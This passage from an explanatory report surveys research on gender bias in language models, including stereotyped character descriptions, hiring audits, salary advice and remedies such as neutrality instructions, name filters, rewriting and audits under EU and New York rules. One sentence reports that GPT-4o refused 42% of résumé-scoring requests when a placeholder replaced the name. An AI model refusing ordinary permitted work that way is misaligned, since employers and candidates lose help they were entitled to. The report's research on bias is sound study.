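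Compared with the base model, the odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of post-training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model made half of its artists women, for example, these ratios would raise the share to 70%, 73% and 76%. Post-training therefore seems to have made characters more likely to be women without removing occupational stereotypes, since carpenters were still almost always men.

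The rise after the first stage may reflect a change in the prompt. The base model couldn't follow instructions, so it received the beginning of a story to continue, while the later versions received a request. The three later versions had the same prompt, but their odds ratios have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, so the further rise is uncertain.

The example answers don't explain the shift either. They contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men.

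When the prompt did state the gender, post-training made the stories about men more varied in content at every stage. For women, the increase was small after the first stage and not significant after the other two. More uniform stories about women could reflect stereotyping, but the experiment didn't measure which traits the stories mentioned.

Other experiments also suggest that post-training changes direct answers more than hidden associations. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) followed two small Llama models through alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make answers acceptable. In the larger model, explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed about the same. The tests covered the association between men and careers but did not cover empathy.

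Alignment can increase bias on indirect measures. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), alignment lowered explicit racial bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. The paper's proposed explanation is that aligned models treated "black" and "white" as colours rather than races. When the prompts used names instead, implicit bias was 38.5%. This explanation may not apply to gender, since "woman" has no similar second meaning.

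GenderBench's results were similar: models rarely agreed with stereotypes openly but often made stereotyped guesses. Pikuliak tested only finished models, so the results can't show that post-training created this difference. *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation* (2026), an in-house study of 23 newer, leading models by the company Giskard, found harmful stereotypes in stories from every model, including many that the models themselves classified as harmful when asked.

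#### The wording of the prompt

Dai and colleagues showed that the language of a prompt and an assigned identity can change how often a model links empathy with women. In *Guilt by Association* (2026), nine models guessed a person's gender from a sentence that mentioned a concept associated with women or men, and even a passing mention influenced their guesses. When the sentence mentioned a female-associated concept that had nothing to do with the person, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all concepts, an unrelated mention shifted the guesses 73% as much as a sentence in which the person was actively engaged with the concept.

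Suppose a prompt mentions that an applicant's office is next to a ballet school (an invented example). Someone who believes most dancers are women has no reason to conclude anything about the applicant, but a model might, because any word in the prompt can affect its answer. "Association" is therefore often a better description than "belief". The effect was already present in base models, so post-training can't be its only source.

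The starting rate of 14.2% also makes Dai and colleagues' result harder to interpret. These models didn't assume a woman by default, while those in GenderBench wrote mostly female characters. The default seems to depend on the task, so only control stories in the same format could show how much the default contributed to the 91%.

#### Instructions, and what students wrote

A prompt can also state a stereotype outright. Hossain and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to suggest stereotyped careers, to believe that men are "naturally driven, ambitious, and suited to leadership" and women "naturally warm, supportive", and to deny being biased. With this instruction, its career plans for men were 34.3 percentage points more agentic than its plans for women (d = 1.90), compared with 1.9 points with a neutral instruction.

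This proves that an instruction can create a large gap, but it doesn't explain why models have one without being told to.

The 40 students who wrote career plans without AI were one of three groups. Another 83 students used either the neutral or the biased assistant:

| Students' help | Agentic sentences, men | Agentic sentences, women | Gap in points | Plans with a stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
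| No AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 11.7 | 45.0% |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 3.2 | 39.0% |
| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 24.2 | 71.4% |

The bias passed into the students' writing. The gender gap differed significantly between the three groups (p = 0.014), and the biased assistant mainly made plans for women much less agentic. The smaller gap with the neutral assistant is less certain. It came mostly from less agentic plans for men, and all three groups were small.

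Hossain and colleagues suggest that students can internalise stereotypes this way without noticing. The experiment can't distinguish internalising from copying, because students could ask the assistant for a full plan and then edit it. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported anything unusual about its suggestions. On average, they rated the assistant's influence on their choice of career at 3.50 out of 5, slightly below the neutral group's 3.71.

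## Do warmer descriptions cost women jobs or pay?

Most of the experiments so far measured only what a model writes about women and men. A warm description can cost a woman a job only if a recruiter or a screening model reads it and rates her lower as a result. Researchers have tested three separate links:

- whether the wording of a description changes what people think of a candidate
- whether the wording changes how a model scores the candidate
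- whether a gender cue changes a model's decision when the rest of the application stays the same

Audits have studied the candidate's gender far more than any other cue. Those gender audits give the woman and the man the same résumé, so the results can't show whether a warmer résumé would hurt her chances of being hired or lower her pay.

For a single word, the effects combine like this:

gap between women and men = effect of the gender cue + (share of women given the word − share of men given it) × effect of the word

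GPT-5 used "empathetic" in 44% of its answers about women and 8% of those about men. If the word lowered a candidate's chance of an interview by 5 percentage points, women's average chance would fall by (0.44 − 0.08) × 5 = 1.8 points relative to men's. A 5-point increase, which might occur for a nursing job, would give women a 1.8-point advantage instead. The 5-point effect is hypothetical, because none of the experiments below measured the effect of a single trait word.

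### What people make of the wording

In a study by Madera and colleagues, psychology professors gave lower ratings to applicants with more communal letters, but those applicants may have differed in other ways too. An experiment can avoid this problem by controlling which letter each reader sees.

Rueda and Eberhardt (2025), in *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?*, ran two experiments of this kind, one with academic economists and one with a broader group of college-educated people. They compared letters that praise ability with "grindstone" letters that praise hard work. The type of letter affected recruitment, and recommenders chose letters differently depending on the candidate's gender, partly because they had mistaken beliefs about which letters work.

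This is better evidence that wording matters to human readers. But hard work is not a communal trait, and a reader could reasonably learn different things from "brilliant" and "diligent". The result doesn't show how a recruiter would react to "empathetic".

### What models make of the wording

Models can score a résumé differently when only its presentation changes. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each résumé in five forms. One was a plain list of bullet points. The other four added redundant phrases, turned the bullets into paragraphs, polished the prose or imitated the errors software makes when extracting text from a document. An automatic check removed versions that changed the candidate's qualifications.

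Chen and Xiao had six small open models score each résumé separately, then compared candidates' scores in pairs. Changing the presentation changed the outcome in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and prompt format. Going from a tie to a narrow lead counts as a change, so a changed outcome doesn't always mean that the other candidate won. Chen and Xiao didn't vary gender or trait words, so the experiment shows that these models are sensitive to presentation in general.

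#### Hedging

Hedging is closer to a gendered style. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, wrote two answers with the same content to each of 100 interview questions, one with phrases such as "I think" and "perhaps" and one without. Seven models scored the confident answers 3.28 on average and the hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. The abstract gives the difference as 25.6%, but that is roughly how much higher the confident answers scored.

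Women probably lose much less than 20% by hedging more than men do. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research on job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men used 20.3. The experiment compared answers with and without hedging, a far bigger difference than two extra hedges per 1,000 words. Hedging also expresses uncertainty, so a penalty for hedging doesn't imply a penalty for warm words such as "supportive".

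#### From a name to a description to a score

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examines the whole chain from a candidate's name to a description to a score. Four models, including GPT-4o-mini, summarised 1,073 invented résumés for real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one for each combination of two genders and four racial groups. Each summary had three factual sentences and one that evaluated how well the candidate suited the job. The models had to refer to the candidate as "they" so that pronouns wouldn't reveal gender.

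Nghiem and colleagues then gave some of these texts to two judge models, which scored how well the candidate fitted the job on a ten-point scale. Some groups scored consistently higher than others when the judges read the original résumés, but the differences became negligible when they read only the evaluative sentence. In this experiment, descriptions written under women's names did not consistently lower those candidates' scores.

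The evaluative sentences did make individual scores less stable. The table shows how often the highest and lowest scores for the same résumé under its eight names differed by at least two points:

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Evaluative sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

Larger differences in agentic wording went with larger differences in score, so the judges seemed to respond to how forcefully a sentence described the candidate. But no group received the lower score more often than the others. Much of the variation was random. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name greatly altered the wording, running the same name again also altered it greatly.

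This is fairly strong evidence against a large, general penalty for women in this format. It is weaker evidence about the adjectives in the GPT-5 experiment, because one sentence about job fit leaves little room for words such as "empathetic". The Bocconi researchers, whose models wrote whole résumés, did find that the wording affected scores.

### Audits in which models favour women

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado asked 22 models to choose the better of two candidates for jobs in 70 professions. Each pair of résumés appeared twice, with the male and female names swapped, so neither gender had better qualifications overall. The models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. All 22 favoured women, and women were chosen more often than men in every profession, although the difference for carpenters was not statistically significant. Adding a line that stated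 each candidate's gender raised the women's share to 58.9%.

The order of the candidates mattered more than their gender. The models chose the first one 63.5% of the time. Because the woman came first in half of the comparisons, the two percentages are enough to work out her chances in each position. If p₁ is her chance when listed first and p₂ her chance when listed second, then

(p₁ + p₂) / 2 = 0.569

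(p₁ + 1 − p₂) / 2 = 0.635

Solving gives p₁ = 0.704 and p₂ = 0.434, so a woman listed first won about 70% of the time, but one listed second won 43% of the time, despite the models' preference for women. An employer who always listed men first would therefore select more men than women.

The preference for women nearly disappeared when the models scored one résumé at a time (d = 0.09). A forced choice can exaggerate a slight leaning, as with GPT-5's ideal candidates, so the preference may not hold when one candidate is clearly better qualified.

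#### Newer and older models

Employers screening applicants usually decide about one person at a time. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) simulated this in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* using about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States. They gave each model an advertisement and an invented candidate and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview. For each of 13 models, they compared 48,048 pairs, each made up of a man and a woman with the same education and work history.

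Only the pairs that received different answers contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, there were 1,750 pairs in which only the man got an interview and 827 in which only the woman did:

(1,750 − 827) / 48,048 = 1.92%

The model favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points. The other two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear difference. The smallest of the ten gaps, for Gemma 4 31B, would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

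Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap between women and men. It accepted only about a quarter of candidates for interview, roughly 28% of women and 22% of men. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men, but this matters less in practice because it accepted 91% of candidates.

### Is post-training the reason?

When Gaebler and colleagues changed the names and pronouns in real applications for teaching jobs, they also found that models scored women somewhat higher. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the audit, suggests that developers may have caused this during post-training while trying to correct the opposite bias.

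The suggestion fits some of the results from Gao and colleagues, who favour a similar explanation. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, the later GPT-4o-mini favoured women by 1.85 points, and the most recent, GPT-5.4-mini, showed no clear difference. Developers might have overcorrected and later improved their methods. Models that favoured women also tended to favour candidates with typically Black names, as one would expect if the same training had affected both preferences.

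However, the comparison between generations relies on a single model from 2023, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women. The two audits may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also used different jobs. Most teachers are women, as were about two-thirds of the real applicants, so the job may matter as much as the model's age.

A proper test would give the same applications to a model before and after post-training, which neither group of researchers did. Gadhia and colleagues compared stages of training and found more female characters after post-training, but their models were writing stories rather than choosing employees.

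Gaebler and colleagues usually asked the model to summarise the candidate before giving a score, so a gendered summary could have influenced the score. When they removed the summary step for GPT-3.5, the general pattern remained. At least for that model, the preference for women did not depend on first describing the candidate.

### A choice between "Mr." and "Ms."

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi tested six open models with 332,044 job advertisements from an Indian government website. For each one, the model had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" and "Ms. X". There were no résumés, so the model had only the advertisement and the titles to go on. The researchers also reversed the order of the titles:

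| Model | Chose the woman | Chose the woman with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Three of the six models chose women more often in both orders of the candidates, and only Qwen and Llama 3.1 consistently favoured men, although according to the abstract most of the models tend to favour men. The sixth model, Ministral, chose almost entirely by the order of the candidates, even though its results look like an extreme case of bias against women.

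#### Which words shifted the choice?

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi looked more closely at Llama 3.1 because its overall result hardly changed with the order. They used a regression to predict its probability of choosing the woman from the words in the advertisement, with a penalty that dropped uninformative words. The remaining words explained about half of the variation in advertisements that the regression had not seen. These are some examples:

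| Subject | Associated with choosing a woman | Associated with choosing a man |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Empathy, sincerity, honesty | Aggression, vigilance |
| Leading people | Influencing, motivating, mentoring | Managing, supervising |
| Thinking | Curiosity, imagination | Automatization, standardization |
| Computing | Microsoft Office, typing | Advanced coding, big data |
| Working conditions | Remote work, flexible schedules | Travel, night shifts |

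The first row fits the stereotype of empathetic women, which in this setting helps women, at least for jobs that require empathy. The stereotype of analytical men also has some support, since words for cognitive skills leaned towards men overall, though "curiosity" and "imagination" leaned towards women. "Influencing" also leaned towards women, but "influential" was in the class of adjectives that GPT-5 used more for men.

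The regression doesn't show that any of these words caused the choice, because the model may have responded to the kind of job instead.

An experiment can change the words deliberately. As reported in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, women scored lower when the advertisement used agentic language. The average scores for both genders make this look less like a simple penalty:

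| Advertisement | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.72 | 6.85 |
| Communal | 7.53 | 7.11 |

Women scored only 0.13 points below men for agentic advertisements and 0.42 points above them for communal ones, so much of the change in women's scores reflects an advantage in communal jobs. The effect remained when the researchers hid the job titles, which ranged from "Regional Director" to "Patient Care Coordinator". But the remaining text still described different kinds of work, so the advertisements differed in more than a few trait words. The experiment varied the description of the job and kept the candidate's description the same.

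#### Better-paid jobs for men

A model can choose women for half of all jobs and still choose them for the lower-paid half. To test for this, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi adjusted each model's threshold so that it chose women for 50% of the advertisements, then compared the advertised wages.

The jobs for which Llama 3.1 and Granite chose women paid about 9% less than those for which they chose men. The figure was about 48% for Gemma and 57% for Ministral. Llama 3 was the exception, choosing women for jobs that paid about 16% more. (These percentages are converted from differences in the logarithm of wages.)

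For Llama 3.1, the wage gap disappeared among advertisements for the same occupation in the same state with similar requirements. The model seems to have chosen women for lower-paid occupations rather than for lower-paid vacancies within an occupation.

### Salary advice for the same candidate

Women can also receive lower salary suggestions for the same job. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, asked models to advise a candidate who was about to negotiate a job offer. The first experiment used 6,000 prompts, each about a marketing manager, IT manager or management consultant who was 35 or 45 and stated their gender. The models recommended salaries that were $2,408 higher on average for men than for women (95% confidence interval $2,097 to $2,720). Men got the higher figure in all six combinations of job and age.

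In a second experiment with 80,000 prompts, only names and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended higher pay for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. Born and colleagues sensibly put more weight on the fact that all four models favored men than on the average gap of $5,820, which depends on how the models are weighted. The models also gave men a wider negotiating range.

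If a man and a woman both obtained the suggested salaries, which differ by $2,408, and then received 3% annual raises, he would have earned about $27,600 more after ten years. They might ignore the advice, though, or the employer might refuse. Born and colleagues didn't test how people use the suggestions, but they cite research showing that expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome.

#### What to ask for besides money

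The models also suggested different priorities for women and men. In the first experiment, advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of the mentions of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of the mentions of stock options. Advice about standard benefits such as health insurance was much more balanced.

In the second experiment, Born and colleagues had the models rank 25 items that a candidate could negotiate. When the candidate was a woman rather than a man, the odds of a higher ranking were 2.32 times as high for remote work and 2.26 times as high for parental leave, but 0.61 times as high for stock options and 0.75 times as high for a salary increase. The difference was significant for every item except wellness programmes.

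In a test of whether these differences followed traditional roles, 500 American adults rated how strongly they associated each item with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The items the models ranked higher for women were mostly those the respondents associated with caregivers, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in the expected direction.

The candidates had said nothing about children or preferences, so Born and colleagues argue that the models were applying a group average to an individual. They also cite evidence that women's and men's stated preferences for family-friendly conditions become more alike when people are reminded of the long-term cost in pay. Both points count against defending the advice as a reasonable guess on the grounds that women may care more about flexible work on average. That argument is weakest for the salary figures, because a preference for working from home is no reason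 to ask for less money when everything else about the job is the same.

### How can a model prefer women and suggest lower pay?

Three of the models that gave salary advice were also tested in the audit by Gao and colleagues. In that audit, Llama 3.3 70B was 0.53 percentage points more likely to offer an interview to women than to men, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash treated women and men about equally. Yet all three recommended lower salaries for women, so the difference between the interview and salary results can't be explained just by researchers testing different models.

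The most obvious difference is the task. Choosing an employee calls for a judgement about merit, and the two candidates are equally qualified. Suggesting a salary may be more like predicting what such a person earns, and women earn less on average. Developers may also have trained models more carefully to avoid discrimination in hiring than in salary advice. Both explanations are plausible, but these experiments don't test them.

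The direction of the gender gap can also depend on the occupation. The Bocconi researchers found lower scores for women in male-dominated jobs and higher scores in female-dominated jobs. In Rozado's experiment, the preference for women was stronger in professions where more women work (r = 0.48). Gaebler and colleagues studied only teaching, and Born and colleagues studied three professional jobs, so neither result shows a general bias for or against women.

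How gender is signaled can also affect the results. "Ms. X" conveys almost nothing besides gender, while a full résumé gives the model a work history to consider along with the name. In the Bocconi tests of pay, replacing labels with names reversed the direction of the effect for GPT 5.4 in occupations with large pay gaps.

GPT-3.5 wrote warmer letters for women, gave them higher scores for teaching jobs and offered them fewer interviews for entry-level jobs. Its warmer wording for women evidently doesn't predict which gender it will favour in a particular decision. These results could arise even if the warm wording itself neither helped nor hurt women.

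An audit finding that a model favours women also doesn't prove that warm wording is harmless. Suppose a screening model prefers women by 1.85 points when the résumés are identical, as GPT-4o-mini did. If women's résumés contained "empathetic" more often, and this put them at a disadvantage of 1.8 points (the invented figure from the start of this section), the two effects would almost cancel. Women and men would get interviews at nearly the same rate, even though the wording still reduced women's chances.

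Lower salary suggestions can arise without any warm wording. The male and female candidates in the salary experiments had the same qualifications, and nobody had described the women as empathetic. A woman who removed every warm adjective from her résumé could still get a lower figure than an equally qualified man when she asked a chatbot what salary to request.

### Changing one word

Measuring the cost of a trait word would take a fairly simple experiment. Researchers could write a short description of a candidate and make four versions of it:

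| | Presented as a woman | Presented as a man |
|---|---|---|
| "Analytical, empathetic and curious" | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| "Analytical, persuasive and curious" | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Researchers would show each recruiter or model one version of a candidate's description, along with a job advertisement, and ask whether to interview the candidate. The versions would differ only in the candidate's gender and in whether they say "persuasive" or "empathetic", so comparing them would show the effect of each change. If the word made a bigger difference for women than for men, that would suggest that readers apply the stereotype to women in particular. The experiment should cover several occupations, since the same word could help a nurse and hurt a sales manager. A second set of descriptions could replace "analytical" with a neutral word to test the effect of losing analytical language.

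If about half of the candidates got an interview, a study would need roughly 3,100 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point effect of the word. It would need about four times as many to find out whether the effect was 5 points larger for women than for men. Collecting that many decisions is cheap with a model but expensive with human recruiters.

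## Can instructions, rewriting or audits remove the difference?

The simplest remedy is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore gender, which an employer can do without access to the model's inner workings. Carlos Carrasco Farré says in SMC España's collection that, in his experience, many companies rely on such instructions. Experiments suggest that they have little effect on gender differences in scores and mixed effects on those in written text.

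### Telling the model to be neutral

The Bocconi researchers, who had six models write and score résumés, tried two instructions. Asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women overcorrected, raising women's scores by more than 20% according to Carrasco Farré, when the largest penalty women had faced was about 2.7%. The Russian news site SecurityLab reports that this happened whatever the occupation, so women's scores also rose in jobs where they already had an advantage.

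A request to favour women overshoots because it specifies which way to move the scores but not how far, and the right amount would differ between electricians and nurses. The failure of the neutral request is harder to explain. The model may not adjust for gender in a separate step that an instruction could switch off.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested a more explicit instruction in Japan. A model converted 60 real, anonymised résumés from finance and healthcare to the standard Japanese format. Each résumé then appeared under 12 men's and 12 women's first names, always with the surname Sato. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for a high-status job (finance manager or doctor) and a lower-status one (secretary or nurse).

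Without any instruction, these models scored women 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. An employer who asked them to favour women would probably have increased this bias.

The instruction told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the résumé. The table shows the advantage for women in four of the models, measured as the average difference within pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences:

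| Model | No instruction | Neutrality instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.383 | 0.287 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.310 | 0.242 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.153 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.072 | 0.125 |

Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction produced no meaningful reduction. That is fair as practical advice, but the advantage shrank by a fifth to a half in three of the four models. The confidence intervals before and after overlap in all four, so part of the change may be noise. In Llama, the preference for women became statistically significant only after the researchers told the model to ignore gender.

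### Instructions and written text

Wan and Chang added an instruction to avoid bias to the prompts for their biographies, professor reviews and reference letters. They report the result as a variance between groups, which is hard to picture. For two groups it can be converted back into a gap in their score, the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones:

gap = √(2 × variance)

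These are the approximate gender gaps before and after the instruction. (The "before" figures differ slightly from the gaps given earlier, probably because the variances are averages over three runs.)

| Text | ChatGPT | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 8.7 → 7.7 | 11.0 → 6.2 | 8.6 → 8.3 |
| Professor reviews | 6.7 → 5.6 | 8.6 → 15.7 | 11.7 → 4.6 |
| Reference letters | 9.3 → 2.5 | 10.9 → 11.8 | 9.5 → 6.9 |

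The gender gap shrank in seven of the nine cases, although the paper's abstract says that the instruction fails to resolve the bias and frequently makes it worse. That description fits the other comparisons better, since differences between racial groups grew in four of the nine cases and differences between groups defined by both race and gender grew in five.

With the instruction, the gender gap in ChatGPT's reference letters almost disappeared, but the standard deviation between racial groups rose from about 2.8 points to 7.2. Someone who checked only for gender differences could have wrongly concluded that the instruction had fixed the letters.

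A variance also doesn't show which gender the difference favors. The gap of 15.7 in Mistral's professor reviews could mean that the instruction made the old bias worse, or that it overcorrected, making women's reviews much more agentic than men's. An employer would need to know which had happened before changing the instruction again.

### Taking out the name

The second remedy in the Japanese study was a filter that replaced the candidate's name with a placeholder before the model received the résumé. The filter found every name, and the advantage for women almost vanished.

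This result was almost inevitable, because the man's and the woman's résumés differed only in the name, so removing it made the two prompts identical. The test confirms that the filter works on Japanese names and that the name caused the bias. But it can't show how well the filter would work on real applicants, whose hobbies, schools and career breaks also differ. The Bocconi classifier could still identify the gender behind 81% of AI-written résumés after the researchers had removed the names and pronouns.

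GPT-4o refused to answer 42% of the time when a placeholder replaced the name, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. A company would need a rule for handling these refusals, because it would lose good candidates if it treated them as rejections.

Hiding the name may be more useful for writing than for scoring. If a model writes a summary of "the candidate" from a record that doesn't reveal gender, and ordinary software adds the name and pronouns afterwards, gender can't affect whether the model calls the candidate "empathetic" or "persuasive". The method is harder to apply in languages such as Italian, where adjectives also change with gender. It doesn't work in a chat where the user has already mentioned being a woman.

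Adding facts is the remedy job seekers control most directly. When the Bocconi researchers supplied details of education and experience, the résumés for women and men became more alike, but the scoring bias remained. Bot Mutiny plausibly attributes the greater similarity to concrete information leaving the model less room to invent a generic profile.

### Rewriting the finished text

Another approach is to edit the text after the model has written it. Another version of the paper on agentic and communal sentences, subtitled *Benchmarking and Mitigating Language Agency Social Biases in LLMs*, proposes a method called Mitigation via Selective Rewrite. The classifier labels every sentence, then a language model rewrites the communal ones in a more agentic style and leaves the rest unchanged. The paper reports that this was more effective and more reliable than an instruction in the prompt.

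Some of that success follows from arithmetic. Suppose that a share *a* of the sentences is agentic at first, and that the rewriting succeeds for a share *s* of the communal ones. The agentic share then becomes

a + s × (1 − a)

and the gap between men and women shrinks to (1 − s) times its original size. In ChatGPT's letters without any correction, 57.9% of the sentences about men and 53.3% of those about women were agentic, a gap of 4.6 percentage points. If the rewriting succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure), the shares would be 91.6% and 90.7%, a gap of only 0.9 points. But now more than nine sentences in ten would be agentic for everyone, and the letters would have lost most of what they said about kindness or cooperation.

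Removing mentions of warmth and empathy would be a loss for some candidates. A nurse who sat with dying patients may want her letter to mention it. Rewriting can also make a true sentence false. If "was part of the team that opened the clinic" becomes "led the opening of the clinic", the letter is more agentic, but the referee has signed a claim that exaggerates the candidate's role.

If the same classifier selects sentences for rewriting and grades the results, its mistakes won't show up. A sentence it wrongly labels agentic isn't rewritten and then counts as a success. People who haven't seen the labels should grade at least a sample.

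Job seekers can rewrite a model's draft themselves, and Bot Mutiny advises them to check that the achievements and responsibilities in it are still accurate. But a candidate who replaces the model's polished phrases with her own might make her CV more truthful but lower its score. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* tested two recruitment platforms in 2026 and found that generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, despite lacking obvious information.

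### What should a correction aim for?

Selective rewriting assumes that agentic language is better and that women should get more of it. A developer could instead try to equalise the trait counts, allow only words that the candidate's record justifies, or leave out personality adjectives when the record contains no evidence of personality.

Equal counts are the easiest to check. In a matched pair, the two candidates have done exactly the same things, so no fact about them can explain why one is "empathetic" and the other "persuasive". The aim can be written as

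P(word | record, woman) = P(word | record, man)

for every word and every record. A company can test this by counting, without deciding which words are flattering or what makes a good engineer.

However, a model could meet this standard by calling everyone empathetic, with or without evidence. Equal counts also make little sense when real applicants have different records. If more of the women in a group have worked as counsellors, accurate descriptions will contain "empathetic" more often for the women. To make the totals match, the model would have to withhold the word from some of the counsellors or apply it to people whose records don't support it.

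Requiring evidence deals with both problems. A referee can defend "analytical" by pointing to a statistical report that the candidate wrote, and a recruiter can check it. But a candidate's record usually justifies more words than fit in a short description. Someone who designed a survey of patients and spent hours listening to their complaints could accurately be called either "analytical" or "empathetic". If the model picks "empathetic" for every woman with such a record and "analytical" for every man, each description will pass a fact check, but the descriptions as a group will still follow the stereotype. The equal-counts test is therefore also necessary.

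The case for leaving out adjectives is strongest for prompts like the one in Ullasci's first experiment, where the profiles were only a handful of labels. None of the labels shows whether a person is empathetic or analytical, so any adjective had to come from associations with the labels. The honest answer would have been that there wasn't enough information.

Users may find that answer unhelpful, and many referees want to say something about character. Banning adjectives also wouldn't stop a model from inventing different duties, such as the extra ones in the Bocconi résumés for women, because it can describe duties without trait words.

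A reasonable compromise is to require evidence for every claim about the candidate, including claims about duties, and then test whether the counts are equal across matched pairs. When the record contains very little, the model should write less. The result may be less fluent, but a recommendation that could describe anybody is of little use to an employer.

### Would an audit notice the wording?

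The European Union's AI Act classifies systems intended for recruitment or selection as high-risk, including those that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates. Providers must examine their training and testing data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Employers that use such a system must tell candidates. The Act sets no numerical limit on a gender gap and doesn't require anyone to compare the words used to describe women and men.

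A provider could still decide that gendered summaries are a bias worth examining. These rules probably cover a tool that summarises applicants for a recruiter, but probably not a general chatbot that helps a job seeker with a letter, because the chatbot's developer didn't intend it for selecting staff.

Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would apply to recruitment from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. A company should check the consolidated text before relying on either date.

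New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is much more specific about numbers. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score and calculates what share of each group scored above it. The main result is the impact ratio:

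impact ratio = share of the group above the median / share of the highest-scoring group above the median

If a tool only selects people, the auditor uses selection rates instead of these shares. The auditor must report the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

Suppose that men average 80 points and women 77.8, which is the 2.7% gap from the Bocconi experiment. With equal numbers of men and women and a standard deviation of 10, about 54% of the men and 46% of the women score above the median, for an impact ratio of 0.84. By a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so many readers of the summary would see nothing wrong.

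Wording affects this calculation only if it changes the scores. If a tool described every woman as "supportive" and every man as "strategic" but scored them equally, the ratio would be 1. The law covers tools that output a score, a classification or a recommendation, so it may not cover a tool that only writes descriptions. The city's rules come closest to addressing trait words in a provision for tools that sort candidates into groups, which gives leadership styles as the example. The auditor must calculate the ratios for each group. If a tool labelled applicants "empathetic leaders" and "analytical leaders", the audit would have to include how many women and men got each label, but it would not count the same words in a paragraph of prose.

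These audits also normally use data on real applicants, who differ in more than gender. An impact ratio of 1 can hide a penalty against women if the female applicants were better qualified. A test with matched pairs would reveal that penalty and could also be used to check the wording.

### One occupation at a time

Local Law 144 doesn't require separate ratios for each occupation. Carrasco Farré argues that audits should check each profession separately, because an audit based on averages would pass a system that treats people unfairly in particular jobs. According to SecurityLab, the Bocconi researchers recommend the same, with a separate check at each stage from writing the résumé to the final assessment.

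Penalties for women in some jobs can cancel out advantages in others. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) found the same pattern in a Mexican experiment. They created more than 14,000 CVs in six occupational categories and switched only the name and stated gender. Women's CVs scored higher under a man's name for jobs such as truck driver, and men's scored higher under a woman's name for nursing and primary teaching.

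The Japanese results don't fit this pattern. Women had an advantage in all four jobs, ranging from 0.17 for nurses to 0.26 for secretaries. An audit by occupation would have added little there, but nobody could have known that without looking at the jobs separately, so the exception is a weak argument for relying on averages.

Sample size is a more serious difficulty. If half of the men and 45.2% of the women pass the first filter, the gap is 4.8 points, as in the Bocconi simulation. For a job where one applicant in ten is a woman, an auditor would need about 940 women and 8,450 men to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. Few employers get 9,400 applications for one kind of job in a year. Matched pairs avoid the shortage because the auditor can create as many applications from women as the test requires.

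### A check that an employer could run

An employer who uses a model to describe candidates could run a test like this in a few days:

1. **Choose the records.** Take about 40 past applications, with permission and without identifying details. Include jobs done mostly by men, jobs done mostly by women and some in between.
2. **Swap the gender cue.** Make a woman's and a man's version of each record, changing the name, the pronouns and anything that would contradict them. A third version with no gender cue will help to show which of the two the model treats differently.
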